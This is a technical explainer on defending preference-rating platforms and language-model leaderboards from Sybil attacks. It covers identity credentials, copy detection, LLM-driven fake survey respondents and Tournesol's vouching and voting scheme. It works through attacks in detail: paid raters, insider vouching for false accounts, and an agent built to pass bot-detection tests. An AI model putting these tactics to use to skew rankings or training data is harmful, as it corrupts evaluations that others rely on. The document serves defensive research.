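A working wallet wouldn't automatically limit people to one account. It can prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth, but the owner could give the same proof for a second account, and the site couldn't tell that both accounts belonged to the same person. To prevent this, the wallet would also have to give each site a pseudonym that the owner can't change. Use of the wallet is voluntary, and companies that aren't registered in a member state can't sign up to request data from it, even if they have European customers, so an American voting site without a European subsidiary would have to use another method.

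### Who would still take part

Some people won't show a passport or scan an iris to compare two chatbots. Adler and colleagues point out that a personhood credential reveals less than the identity checks it could replace, but people have to believe this, and few can check the cryptography themselves. A dishonest site could also trick a credential's owner into uploading a passport by claiming that the credential needs renewing.

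Other people can't take part because they lack the documents. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Nearly everyone has a fingerprint or an iris, so biometric issuers could reach many of these people, and other issuers could serve those who object to biometrics. But each extra issuer that a site accepts may let someone open another account.

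As with checking only some accounts, these losses bias the result if the people who leave have different opinions from those who stay. Suppose 5,200 honest voters prefer model A and 4,800 prefer model B, and an attacker adds 500 false votes for B. B wins by 5,300 to 5,200. The site then requires verification, which keeps out all the false votes. If 50% of A's supporters complete the check and 55% of B's do, B still wins, by 2,640 to 2,600. The result is still wrong, and the bias is harder to notice because every account is now genuine. Before making a check compulsory, an operator could invite existing voters to verify and compare the past votes of those who accept with the votes of those who decline.

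Reweighting can restore the balance between known groups. Checks that confirm attributes help by stopping false accounts from claiming to belong to a small group. A personhood credential alone can't confirm attributes, but its owner could combine it with another credential that proves one fact, such as an age range. Reweighting by age won't help if the most privacy-minded people of every age stay away.

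The objection about power is harder to answer. An issuer can refuse credentials to people it dislikes, as a hostile government could do to dissidents. It can also create credentials for people who don't exist. Services can't tell one credential from another, so they wouldn't recognise the false ones. If the list of keys is public, outsiders could notice if it had more keys than there are eligible people, but an issuer with 18 million genuine members could easily hide the 450 false keys needed for the leaderboard attack. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and several competing issuers.

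The conflict of interest is greatest when an issuer has ties to a company whose models people are rating, as World has to OpenAI through Altman. Three of the people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection and states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other particular system.

### Paying real people

Even a perfect check that limits everybody to one account doesn't stop an attacker from paying people to use their own accounts. In the leaderboard simulation, the attacker needed 45,000 interactions. At half a minute per interaction, 450 people could complete them in 50 minutes each, which would cost $3,750 at $10 an hour. That is about 30 times the price of 450 American phone verifications, but very little for a company with $1 million at stake. The recruits don't have to recognise the target model, because software can show them which answer to choose.

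Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes in ordinary elections, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Online, a recruit can get around this by sharing a screen or handing over the account.

Verification does make per-person limits much more effective. With a lifetime limit of four interactions, the same attack needs 11,250 real people, any of whom might report it. If each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 64% with 450 recruits and about 1 in 77,000 with 11,250.

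Attacking a chatbot through user feedback takes far fewer people. With a limit of ten ratings per person, 20 recruits could supply the 200 dishonest ratings used in the experiments on small models. There is a 98% chance that none of them would report the attack.

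## Detecting accounts run by the same person

An operator that does not verify everyone can still look for accounts that seem to be run by the same person. This search is also useful after identity checks, because someone who rents five verified accounts has to operate all five. Unlike the test for unusual voters on Arena, which examines one account at a time, it compares accounts with one another. The search is difficult because whatever one person's accounts have in common, some unrelated people's accounts will share too.

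### Signals and their innocent explanations

On a paid platform, the best evidence that one person runs several accounts is often a shared bank account. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on the labelling platform ChinaCrowds in which six accounts used the same bank account. But couples also share bank accounts, and a worker without one may ask a relative to collect the pay. Public voting sites can't use this evidence because voters leave no payment details.

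A cookie, a small file that a site stores in the browser, can show that two accounts used the same browser, but the users may be family members sharing a tablet or strangers using a library computer. Browser type and screen size are weaker evidence, because thousands of people own the same model of phone. A shared network address is stronger evidence when two accounts use it than when 500 do, as in an office or a student residence. Different addresses are weak evidence that accounts belong to different people, since attackers can change which accounts use which address, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

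Working hours can also connect accounts, because a person rating by hand can use only one account at a time. Suppose two accounts are each active for four hours at random times in the same eight-hour day. They should overlap for about two hours a day, so if they never overlap in a month, they may have one owner. However, two people who take turns on one computer produce the same pattern and also share a device. Accounts that start work at the same moment may be responding to a new batch of tasks.

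Some platforms ask raters to explain their choices, and an unusual phrase or misspelling in two accounts' comments may point to one writer. But colleagues who learned from the same guidelines and people who share a first language can also write alike. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that some people innocently use language models to translate instructions or write more fluently, and that the resulting text varies less than human writing. Two strangers who polish their comments with the same chatbot may therefore look like one person.

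### Why shared errors reveal copying

The labels themselves can also link accounts. Two accounts may agree because one copied the other or because their owners both found the right answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, distinguished between these explanations while studying websites that copy facts from one another. Independent sources often give the same true answer, since a question usually has only one, but they should rarely make the same mistake.

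Suppose a rater gives a particular answer with probability p. Two independent raters both give it with probability p², but an account and its exact copy both give it with probability p. A match on that answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1/p. For raters who are right 80% of the time, a shared correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.25 and a shared error multiplies them by 5.

The table shows the expected results when two such accounts answer the same 200 two-choice questions whose answers the operator already knows.

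| | Both right | Both wrong | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 128 | 8 | 64 |
| One account copies half its answers | 144 | 24 | 32 |
| One account copies all its answers | 160 | 40 | 0 |

Overall agreement also rises with copying, but accurate independent accounts can agree just as often. Two independent experts who are each right 95% of the time agree on about 181 of the 200 questions, and so do two accounts with 80% accuracy if one copies 70% of its answers from the other. On average, the experts share about 0.5 errors and the other two accounts share about 30.

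Dong and colleagues' formula allows for partial copying. If each question has two possible answers and a copier copies each response with probability 0.8, the formula multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 for each shared correct answer and by 4.2 for each shared error, and divides them by 5 for each disagreement. With four possible answers, a shared error multiplies the odds by 12.2, because independent raters who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. Most comparisons offer only two or three choices, so each shared error is weaker evidence.

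The calculation also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose 95% of raters correctly answer each of 160 easy questions, but only 20% correctly answer each of 40 misleading ones. Average accuracy is still 80%, but two independent raters now share 26 errors instead of 8. Raters who learned the same mistaken rule in training will share even more. One of Dong and colleagues' extensions reduces this problem by treating a common wrong answer as weak evidence. An operator can likewise count mainly the errors that few other raters make.

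If the operator does not know the answers, it has to infer them from the same accounts that may be copying. In Dong and colleagues' example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Their method alternates between estimating which sources copy and estimating the true answers, giving less weight to suspected copies. At first, it assigns two independent sources an 87% chance of being linked because they agree on three employers. This falls to 18% once all three answers are estimated to be true. The chance stays high for the copying sources because they share false answers. The method then gets four of the five employers right, and it gets the fifth when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

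The order of the steps matters because starting with an ordinary majority vote might mark the copied errors as correct, and the copies would then appear to share only correct answers. The Dawid–Skene method fails in much the same way when it gives copied accounts a high reliability.

### Matters of taste

When raters compare responses by taste, no choice is wrong, so an operator can't look for shared errors. It could count how often two accounts both make a choice that most people reject, but these matches are weaker evidence than shared errors. If 40% of raters choose the less popular response in each pair, a match on that choice multiplies the odds of copying by only 2.5. Over 200 pairs, two unrelated raters would both choose the less popular response 32 times on average, compared with 80 times for two copies.

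Two honest raters with the same minority taste can exceed both figures. If the less popular response is always the shorter one and both raters always prefer short answers, they share 200 minority choices without copying. The test treats unrelated tastes as the only alternative to copying, so it also flags people who happen to agree. It is therefore most likely to wrongly flag raters from small groups with shared tastes.

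An operator can get a better standard for judging agreement between accounts by showing raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. If people repeat their own choices on close comparisons 85% of the time, two accounts that agree on 99% of them match each other more closely than a person matches their own earlier choices. That would be good evidence of copying, unless the raters follow a simple rule such as always choosing the shorter answer.

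Two accounts may also share too few items for the operator to compare them. If the operator assigns each item to three of 1,000 accounts at random, an account that has judged 5,000 items shares only about ten with any other account. On ten questions with known answers, independent raters with 80% accuracy would share 0.4 errors on average and copies would share two, a difference too small to tell them apart. On a site where visitors write their own prompts, two accounts may share no items at all.

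### Fifty million pairs

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when an operator applies it to every pair of accounts. A platform with 10,000 accounts has

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs. If the test wrongly flags one innocent pair in 1,000, it flags about 50,000 of them. Suppose 50 people each run five accounts. Each person's accounts form ten pairs, so there are only 500 real pairs to find. Even if the test finds them all, 99% of the flagged pairs are innocent. Each honest account also appears in about ten flagged pairs, so an operator that suspended every account in a flagged pair would suspend nearly everyone.

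In the example with 200 equally hard questions, about one independent pair in 800 is falsely flagged if the threshold is 18 shared errors. To keep the chance of any false alarm on the whole platform below 5%, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of pairs. This allows one false alarm per billion tests and raises the threshold to 30 shared errors. The test still catches about 97% of accounts that copy everything, but only about 12% of those that copy half their answers, down from more than 90% at the lower threshold.

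The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of flagged pairs that are innocent, rather than trying to prevent every false alarm. If the 500 real pairs are full copies and the operator allows 5% of flagged pairs to be innocent, the threshold falls to about 26 shared errors. Neither correction helps if the test is based on a wrong model of innocent behaviour. With the 40 misleading questions, about 13% of honest pairs share at least 30 errors, so even the strictest threshold would flag more than six million pairs.

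A second signal can reduce the number of pairs to test. If the operator compares labels only for accounts that have used the same device or payment details, and each account is linked to 20 others in this way, there are 100,000 pairs to test instead of 50 million. At one false alarm per 1,000 pairs, the test would flag about 100 innocent pairs. The remaining pairs include many housemates and colleagues, who are more likely than strangers to share training and opinions.

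### Looking for groups

One person's accounts should all resemble one another, whereas random false alarms are scattered across pairs. With 10,000 honest accounts and one false alarm per 1,000 pairs, chance would produce about 167 groups of three in which every pair is suspicious, but only 0.0004 such groups of four, which have six pairs each. Flagging only groups of four or more in which every pair is suspicious therefore removes nearly all random false alarms, though it misses people who run only two or three accounts. Ten colleagues with the same trainer could still be flagged, because their similarities are not random.

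If an operator puts two accounts in the same group whenever a chain of suspicious pairs connects them, the 50,000 false alarms will join almost the whole platform into one group. Yuan and colleagues avoid this with a four-step method that uses average similarity.

1. For each pair of workers, it adds 1 for every shared question on which they agree, subtracts 1 for every disagreement, and takes the average. It then reduces the result if they share few questions. A single shared question gets 13% of full weight, three get 37% and ten get 86%.
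2. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average. It stops when the similarity is no higher than one would expect between an honest worker and an account that guesses, plus a small margin.
3. It checks each group's answers to about ten questions with known answers, and labels a group as Sybils if its accuracy is too low.
4. It compares new workers with the existing groups after they have answered a few questions.

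The researchers simulated attacks in which 60 of 100 workers were Sybils that mostly gave the same random answers. With two possible answers per question, the method caught 83% of the Sybils, and 84% of the workers it flagged were Sybils. It did better when questions had more possible answers. Removing the flagged workers raised the accuracy of the final answers from 51% to 85%.

These results depend on how common the Sybils are. The figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about nine of the 40 honest workers, or nearly a quarter. At the same rates, a platform with 100 Sybils among 10,000 accounts would flag 83 Sybils and about 2,350 honest accounts. Performance could be worse in practice, since Yuan and colleagues found small groups of Sybils harder to detect.

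The attack on ChinaCrowds is a more realistic but very small test. The task had 300 questions with two possible answers each, and seven of the 12 workers were Sybils. After 300 answers from ten workers, the method flagged seven accounts. Six were the accounts linked to the same bank account, and the seventh was a false alarm. The method later classified two new workers correctly after six questions each.

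Yuan and colleagues also tried a method that treats identical actions as suspicious, but it often grouped honest workers with Sybils. The method was designed for social networks, where strangers rarely do the same things at the same time. Honest workers, however, should give the same answer when a question has a right one.

Step 3 limits how useful the researchers' method is for comparison data. They restrict the method to questions with one correct answer, and it clears any group that answers accurately. Like other checks against known answers, it therefore misses a careful worker who enters each judgement through several accounts. Finding this worker requires evidence that one person owns the accounts, such as payment details.

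### Links between accounts

Some platforms let members befriend or vouch for one another. As in the reputation scheme based on maximum flow, false accounts can link freely to one another but depend on honest members for links to everyone else. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that false accounts therefore have unexpectedly few connections to the rest of the network, and that researchers have used this to limit how many accounts one person can obtain.

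*False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks* (Conitzer et al., 2010) proposes excluding every account that a small number of other accounts could cut off from a set of trusted ones. Suppose one dishonest member opens 50 accounts and nobody else links to them. Every route from a trusted account to the 50 passes through that member's original account, so removing it would cut them off. If the operator fears that up to two members will do this together, it can accept only accounts that have a direct link to a trusted account, or at least three routes to trusted accounts with no intermediate account in common.

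Honest newcomers may look the same. Someone whose only two links are to the friends who recommended the site would fail the test, and so would a small community that joined through one member. The operator can wait for them to make more links, but it loses their ratings in the meantime, and people from groups with few existing members will probably wait longest.

The method also depends on honest members refusing links to false accounts, but many people on social networks accept them. *Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) cites measurements from the previous year in which fake accounts joined existing communities rather than forming their own clusters. Labelling platforms often cannot use such methods because their workers have no reason to befriend one another.

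### When a language model does the rating

Software can now make the preference judgments as well as open the accounts. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education. Coherent answers are therefore no longer good evidence that a person wrote them.

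Passing one survey is easier than keeping many accounts on a managed platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that platforms such as Prolific also check devices and track each account's behaviour over time, and that Westwood did not test whether his system could pass these checks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between passing a survey and keeping accounts is sound. They also distinguish automated agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with some of their answers.

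*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) measured how often respondents failed tests for automated agents. The researchers first gave 12 tests to people who took the survey in person and to several AI agents. Some of the tests were useless because many of the people failed them. The researchers kept five, including instructions that only software would see and an analysis of typing patterns. They counted a respondent as suspicious after a single failure.

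| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. If its 200 respondents had behaved like the people tested in person, about five would still have failed, so up to five of the 12 flagged may have been innocent. Mechanical Turk's rate is far too high to explain this way, although some people there may have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers.

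Six agents whose designers did not know the tests failed every time. A seventh designer, who knew all the tests, built an agent that passed the four it tried to pass. However, the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. This would deter a worker who does surveys for the money, but perhaps not a company that wants to influence a ranking. The results also come from surveys, whereas a rater who only clicks on the better of two responses leaves no typing to analyse.

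Partial help from a chatbot is more common and harder to detect. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI for open-ended survey questions. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though this does not prove that they all used a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after the researchers asked them not to. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), blocking copy and paste or showing the question as an image reduces chatbot use but does not end it.

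Language models make it harder to tell whether accounts share an owner. If 20 raters independently ask the same chatbot which response is better, their labels may be as similar as those from one person's 20 accounts, including the same rare errors. The labels then carry little more information than a single judgement, so reducing their weight is reasonable. Banning the raters for running multiple accounts would be a mistake, because each has only one. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* notes that workers who cooperate also give similar answers, so ordinary collusion creates the same ambiguity.

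### Removing, merging and down-weighting

Removing suspected accounts is the simplest response, and it can improve the data. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, with average scores of 2.33 and 0.86. Without the suspicious respondents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. But if a careful person has entered one judgement through five accounts, deleting all five loses a good judgement. And if the accounts belong to five honest people with an unusual taste, the platform loses a view that may be rare in its data.

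Merging accounts keeps one label per item and applies any limit on comparisons to the whole group. If one person owns the accounts, this leaves them with the influence of a single account. Merging two housemates by mistake halves their combined influence, which is less serious than removing them both. But merging requires a yes-or-no decision even when the evidence is uncertain.

Down-weighting avoids this decision. Dong and colleagues' method counts the accounts that gave the same answer one at a time, starting with one of the two most likely to be linked. The first account counted gets a full vote, whether or not it answered first. The weight of each later account is the product of

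1 − cP

over all the accounts already counted, where P is the probability that the two accounts are linked and c is the probability that a linked account copied this answer. With P = 0.4 and c = 0.8, three accounts get weights of 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes. Twenty such accounts get only about 3.1.

Small suspicions can still add up against honest people. If 20 colleagues give the same answer and the operator considers each pair of their accounts 95% likely to be unconnected (P = 0.05), they get about 14 votes instead of 20. Down-weighting is also less visible than removal, so the people affected may never find out and ask for a correction.

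Withholding pay should require stronger evidence than reducing an account's weight. A developer who wrongly reduces a weight can restore it later and retrain the model, but a worker who loses a month's wages may not be able to wait for a correction. The platform could reduce the weight of suspicious labels immediately but stop payment only after it has stronger evidence and the worker has had a chance to appeal. Rilla and colleagues warn that uncertain detection makes decisions to exclude people harder to justify, and they recommend standard procedures for identifying and reporting contaminated responses.

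An appeal should let innocent people prove that they are separate people, which the signals cannot show. Housemates who share a device and a bank account can each present identification or join a video call at the same time. This is similar to Conitzer's protocol for checking only some accounts. Whether a platform has time for such checks depends on the number of false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing 50,000 pairs takes more than 8,000 hours, while reviewing 500 takes about 83.

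Human reviewers also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked experts and online workers to identify fake social-media profiles and found that the online workers' accuracy varied widely. A second reviewer who does not know the first one's decision would reduce the risk that someone loses an account because of one reviewer's error.

The platform must also decide how much to tell a person who appeals. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing the exact tests was especially important for building an agent that could pass them, which is a reason to keep the details private. But a person can't answer an accusation as vague as "suspicious activity". The platform can name the accounts it believes are linked and say whether the evidence comes from payments, devices or answers, without revealing the thresholds it uses to flag accounts.

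## Tournesol, a comparison platform built for unverified accounts

Tournesol is a public website where anyone can open an account, compare YouTube videos and get recommendations based on everyone's comparisons. Its operators let people take part without proving who they are, but limit how much each person can change the result. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring method, which is now published as software called Solidago. By August 2023, more than 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos. On average, each contributor had made about 20 comparisons and each video had appeared in about ten.

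### Trust from an email address and from other people

Tournesol's managers keep a list of email domains that they expect to give each person only one address, including those of the World Health Organization and universities such as EPFL. Someone who registers with an address at a listed domain starts with a trust score of 0.8, while someone who registers with Gmail starts at zero. The listed domains supply the trusted starting point that a reputation system needs to resist copied accounts.

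The Gmail user can gain trust when other contributors vouch that they are a human with only one active account. An algorithm called LipschiTrust turns these vouches into scores:

1. Set each account's trust t to its starting value e, which is 0.8 or 0.
2. Divide each contributor's trust by v + 5, where v is the number of people they have vouched for. The extra 5 means that the first few vouches barely dilute one another.
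3. Pass 80% of the result to each of those people, and cap everyone's trust at 1:

 tₘ = min{1, eₘ + 0.8 Σ tₙ/(vₙ + 5)}, summed over everyone who vouched for m.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

If a contributor with a trust of 0.8 vouches only for the Gmail user, that user gets a trust of 0.8 × 0.8/6 = 0.107. Two such vouches give 0.213. Accounts without a chain of vouches from a listed address stay at zero, however many of them vouch for one another.

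Hoang and colleagues prove that one contributor's vouches can add at most four times that contributor's own trust to the total. The limit is four because each link in a chain of vouches passes on at most 80% of the trust, and 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. No contributor's trust exceeds 1, so no one can add more than four units this way.

The formula does not penalise anyone who vouches carelessly. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, criticise existing trust models for passing trust only forwards, so people who vouch for others are not held accountable when an interaction goes badly. They also note that such models often have no good way to treat newcomers.

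### Voting rights on each video

Tournesol gives newcomers some influence even if nobody has vouched for them. For each video, it adds up the trust of everyone who compared it and allows a total of

2 + 0.1 × (total trust)

in extra voting rights for people with little trust. It then finds the minimum voting right w, up to 1, that uses this allowance:

Σ max(w − tₙ, 0) = 2 + 0.1 Σ tₙ.

Each contributor's voting right is the larger of w and their trust. Everyone gets a voting right of 1 if that would not use the whole allowance. Contributors who keep their comparisons private count half as much, because outsiders cannot audit those comparisons.

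Suppose ten contributors with a trust of 0.8 have compared a video, so the allowance is 2.8. If one Gmail user without vouches joins them, w is 0.98 and all eleven have the same voting right. If 20 such users join instead, they share the 2.8 and get 0.14 each, while the ten keep 0.8. A newcomer with two vouches would keep 0.21 in that case. Trust therefore makes little difference until many untrusted accounts arrive.

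### A personal score on a common scale

When the Gmail user compares two videos, they answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Tournesol fits a separate score model to each person's comparisons, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for strength of preference. If d is the gap between the two scores and r is the strength of the preference divided by 10, the fit minimises

ln(sinh d / d) − r·d

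summed over the person's comparisons, plus a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores. For someone who has made only one comparison, the strongest possible answer produces a gap of 10, and an answer of 5 produces a gap of about 1.7. Repeating a comparison has no effect, because Tournesol uses only the latest answer for each pair.

People choose which videos to compare, so one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 6. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mehestan, an algorithm that addresses this problem by putting the scores on a common scale. For example, suppose the Gmail user scores three videos at 0, 4 and 6, and an established contributor scores the first two at −2 and 0. The contributor's gap is half as large, so halving the Gmail user's scores and then subtracting 2 would put them on the contributor's scale, at −2, 0 and 1. Mehestan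 combines such adjustments from many people and limits the effect of each.

Tournesol takes these suggestions from up to 100 of its most active contributors whose trust is at least 0.1. Hoang and colleagues gave these contributors a large weight because they prioritized accurate scaling over security at this stage. This leaves the scaling vulnerable to false accounts. Someone with a trust of 0.8 can raise four false accounts to just over 0.1 by vouching for them, if the four also vouch for one another. If those accounts then compare enough videos, they can help set the scale for everyone else.

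### The final score and its bound

An ordinary median would let the only person who scored a video decide its result. Tournesol therefore uses a quadratically regularised median, which is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ wₙ|z − θₙ|, with L = 0.1.

Here θₙ is a contributor's scaled score and wₙ is their voting right. Each person pulls the result towards their own score with a force equal to their voting right, no matter how far away that score is. The first term pulls back towards zero, and this pull gets stronger as z moves away. One person with a voting right of 1 who scores a video at 5 can raise it only to 0.1. Ten such people can raise it to 1, and it takes 50 to reach 5. Finally, Tournesol displays z as 100z/√(1 + z²), so that 1 appears as 71 points. (The calculations here leave out a further adjustment that reduces the effect of uncertain personal scores.)

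Lipschitz resilience guarantees that removing one person with a voting right of 1 changes any video's score by at most L. Twenty accounts with that voting right could therefore change it by up to 20L, so the bound does not stop people from gaining influence by opening more accounts. The voting rights limit the accounts' total influence.

### Twenty accounts with one owner

Suppose the ten trusted contributors all score a video at 2, and an attacker without a listed address scores it at −2 from every account.

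| Attacker's accounts | Attacker's total voting right | Ten trusted contributors' total | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 71 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 9.82 | 66 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 9.00 | 58 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 8.31 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 8.00 | 46 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 8.00 | 46 |

The second, third and fourth accounts help the attacker, but the next 16 have no further effect. If every account had a voting right of 1, 20 accounts would drive the score to −71. The minimum voting right had raised the trusted contributors' voting rights from 0.8 to 1. The attack also lowers that minimum, so the underlying score falls by 0.48 instead of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28.

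The attacker does better on videos that no trusted contributor has compared. The allowance for these videos is 2, so two accounts get a full voting right of 1 each and can raise a video to about 20 points. *Tournesol (English)*, a forum that reposts the platform's results, lists a video that ranked 85th of 1,980 over a year with 25 points from seven contributors, so 20 points can matter. The limit applies to each video separately, so the same two accounts can promote hundreds of videos.

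### A trusted user who vouches for 20 false accounts

Now suppose the attacker has a listed address and a trust of 0.8. Without false accounts, the attacker would have a voting right of 1, the other ten contributors would have a combined 10, and the video would score 67. If the attacker vouches for 20 false accounts, each one gets a trust of 0.8 × 0.8/25 = 0.026. After Tournesol adds the allowance for people with little trust, the attacker's 21 accounts have a combined voting right of 4.24, and the video's score falls to 35.

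If the false accounts also vouch for one another, their trust rises to 0.07 each. The attacker's total is then 5.22, and the score falls to 27. Even without any vouches, 20 false accounts would have brought the total to 3.68, so much of this power does not depend on vouching.

With any number of false accounts, the attacker's trust cannot exceed 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 4, which limits their total voting right to 7.2. The ten honest contributors have 8, so they outweigh one dishonest insider, but two insiders could have up to 11.6 between them. An attacker who can get past the email check several times is therefore much more dangerous than one with thousands of Gmail accounts.

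The insider's real friends also lose influence. If the insider had vouched for only one friend, that friend drops from 0.107 to 0.025 when the insider also vouches for the 20 false accounts.

### Twenty honest newcomers

Twenty honest people with Gmail addresses and no vouches get the same weight as the first attacker, 0.14 each and 2.8 in total. If they all dislike the video, its score falls to 46, as it did in that attack. Each of them counts about a sixth as much as a trusted contributor, even though they outnumber the trusted group 20 to ten. This is a drawback of letting unverified people take part without checking them.

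If the attacker's 20 accounts compare the same video, each of the 40 unverified accounts gets 0.07. The attacker takes half of the newcomers' influence, and the trusted contributors lose nothing further. Among 20 honest newcomers, the attacker again gains influence by splitting into more accounts, getting a total of 0.13 with one account, 1.4 with 20 and 2.52 with 180.

Vouching can correct this if the trusted contributors know the newcomers. If all ten vouch for all 20, each newcomer's voting right on the video rises to 0.42, and the newcomers together slightly outweigh the trusted group. Vouching doesn't help newcomers who know nobody on the platform, and people outside universities and large institutions are more likely to know nobody there.

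### Tests of the method

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items. Each item had a true score, and each honest voter reported it on a personal scale. To imitate people who choose what to rate, they hid the best fifth of items from half of the voters and the worst fifth from the other half. They repeated each test 20 times and measured the correlation between the final scores and the true ones.

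An ordinary median failed to recover the true scores because it ignored the differences in scale. Mehestan recovered them when voters had scored enough items. With very sparse data, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, because too few voters had items in common.

In the attack test, malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item, while honest voters scored only about 8% of the items. If 15 of the 150 voters are malicious, each item gets 15 false scores and, on average, about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with L = 0.1 tolerated these attacks much better than a version without a limit, and lost only a little accuracy when everyone was honest. The test covered scaling and aggregation, but not trust and vouching.

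The researchers also prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that everyone shares if enough people score each item and every two voters have items in common that they can use to compare scales. The number of people their proof requires is

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)².

For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, this is 80 × 16 = 1,280 people per item. A typical video on Tournesol has far fewer, so the proof does not show that Tournesol's scores are accurate. A smaller L would give better protection against false accounts but require more people. The researchers conjecture that no method with such a bound can always recover the preferences of a mere majority when voters score only some of the items.

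### What has changed since

The current defaults in Tournesol's *Pipeline* keep the same settings for trust and voting rights. The software is available as a package, *Solidago*, with experiments on synthetic data that anyone can rerun.

The most important change is that the final score now uses a 20% quantile instead of the median. Before the pull towards zero, this is the score that contributors holding 80% of the voting rights match or exceed in their own scores for the video. It favours videos that nearly everyone likes. Someone who scores a video below the current result now pulls four times as hard as someone with the same voting right who scores it above, so promoting a video becomes harder and burying it becomes easier. In the example with ten trusted contributors, three Gmail accounts hold 23% of the voting rights, which is now enough to push the video below zero. Under the median,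 it would still have 50 points.

### Model responses in place of videos

Hoang and colleagues mention using Tournesol to align language models as future work. A developer who applied the same method to comparisons of model responses would first have trouble with the voting rights, which depend on several people judging the same item. Nearly every response on Arena has only one rater, so the formula would give every account a full voting right of 1, whether or not anyone trusted it.

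The developer could apply the allowance to the whole dataset instead. With 10,000 trusted raters at 0.8 each, the allowance would be 802. A million unverified users sharing it would get about 0.0008 each. This would sharply limit the influence of a few hundred false accounts, but it would leave ordinary users with less than a tenth of the total influence.

Scaling would also be difficult because visitors who enter different prompts have no responses in common. The developer could ask everyone to compare a few standard pairs, or fit a small reward model to each rater's comparisons and compare how these models score the same responses. The second option needs more comparisons than most Arena visitors make.

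Even if the developer solved these problems, the bound would cover only the responses that people had rated, but a reward model trained on those scores also scores new responses. To keep the bound for these, the developer would have to run a separate reward model for each rater on every new response and combine the results with the regularised median, which would take a lot of computation with thousands of raters.

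Training can also magnify a small change in scores. Suppose one account raises one response by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, and the training penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. This multiplies the fully trained model's odds of producing the first response instead of the second by e², or about 7.4. Tournesol's bound was designed for a list of recommendations, where a change of 0.1 moves a video by at most ten points.
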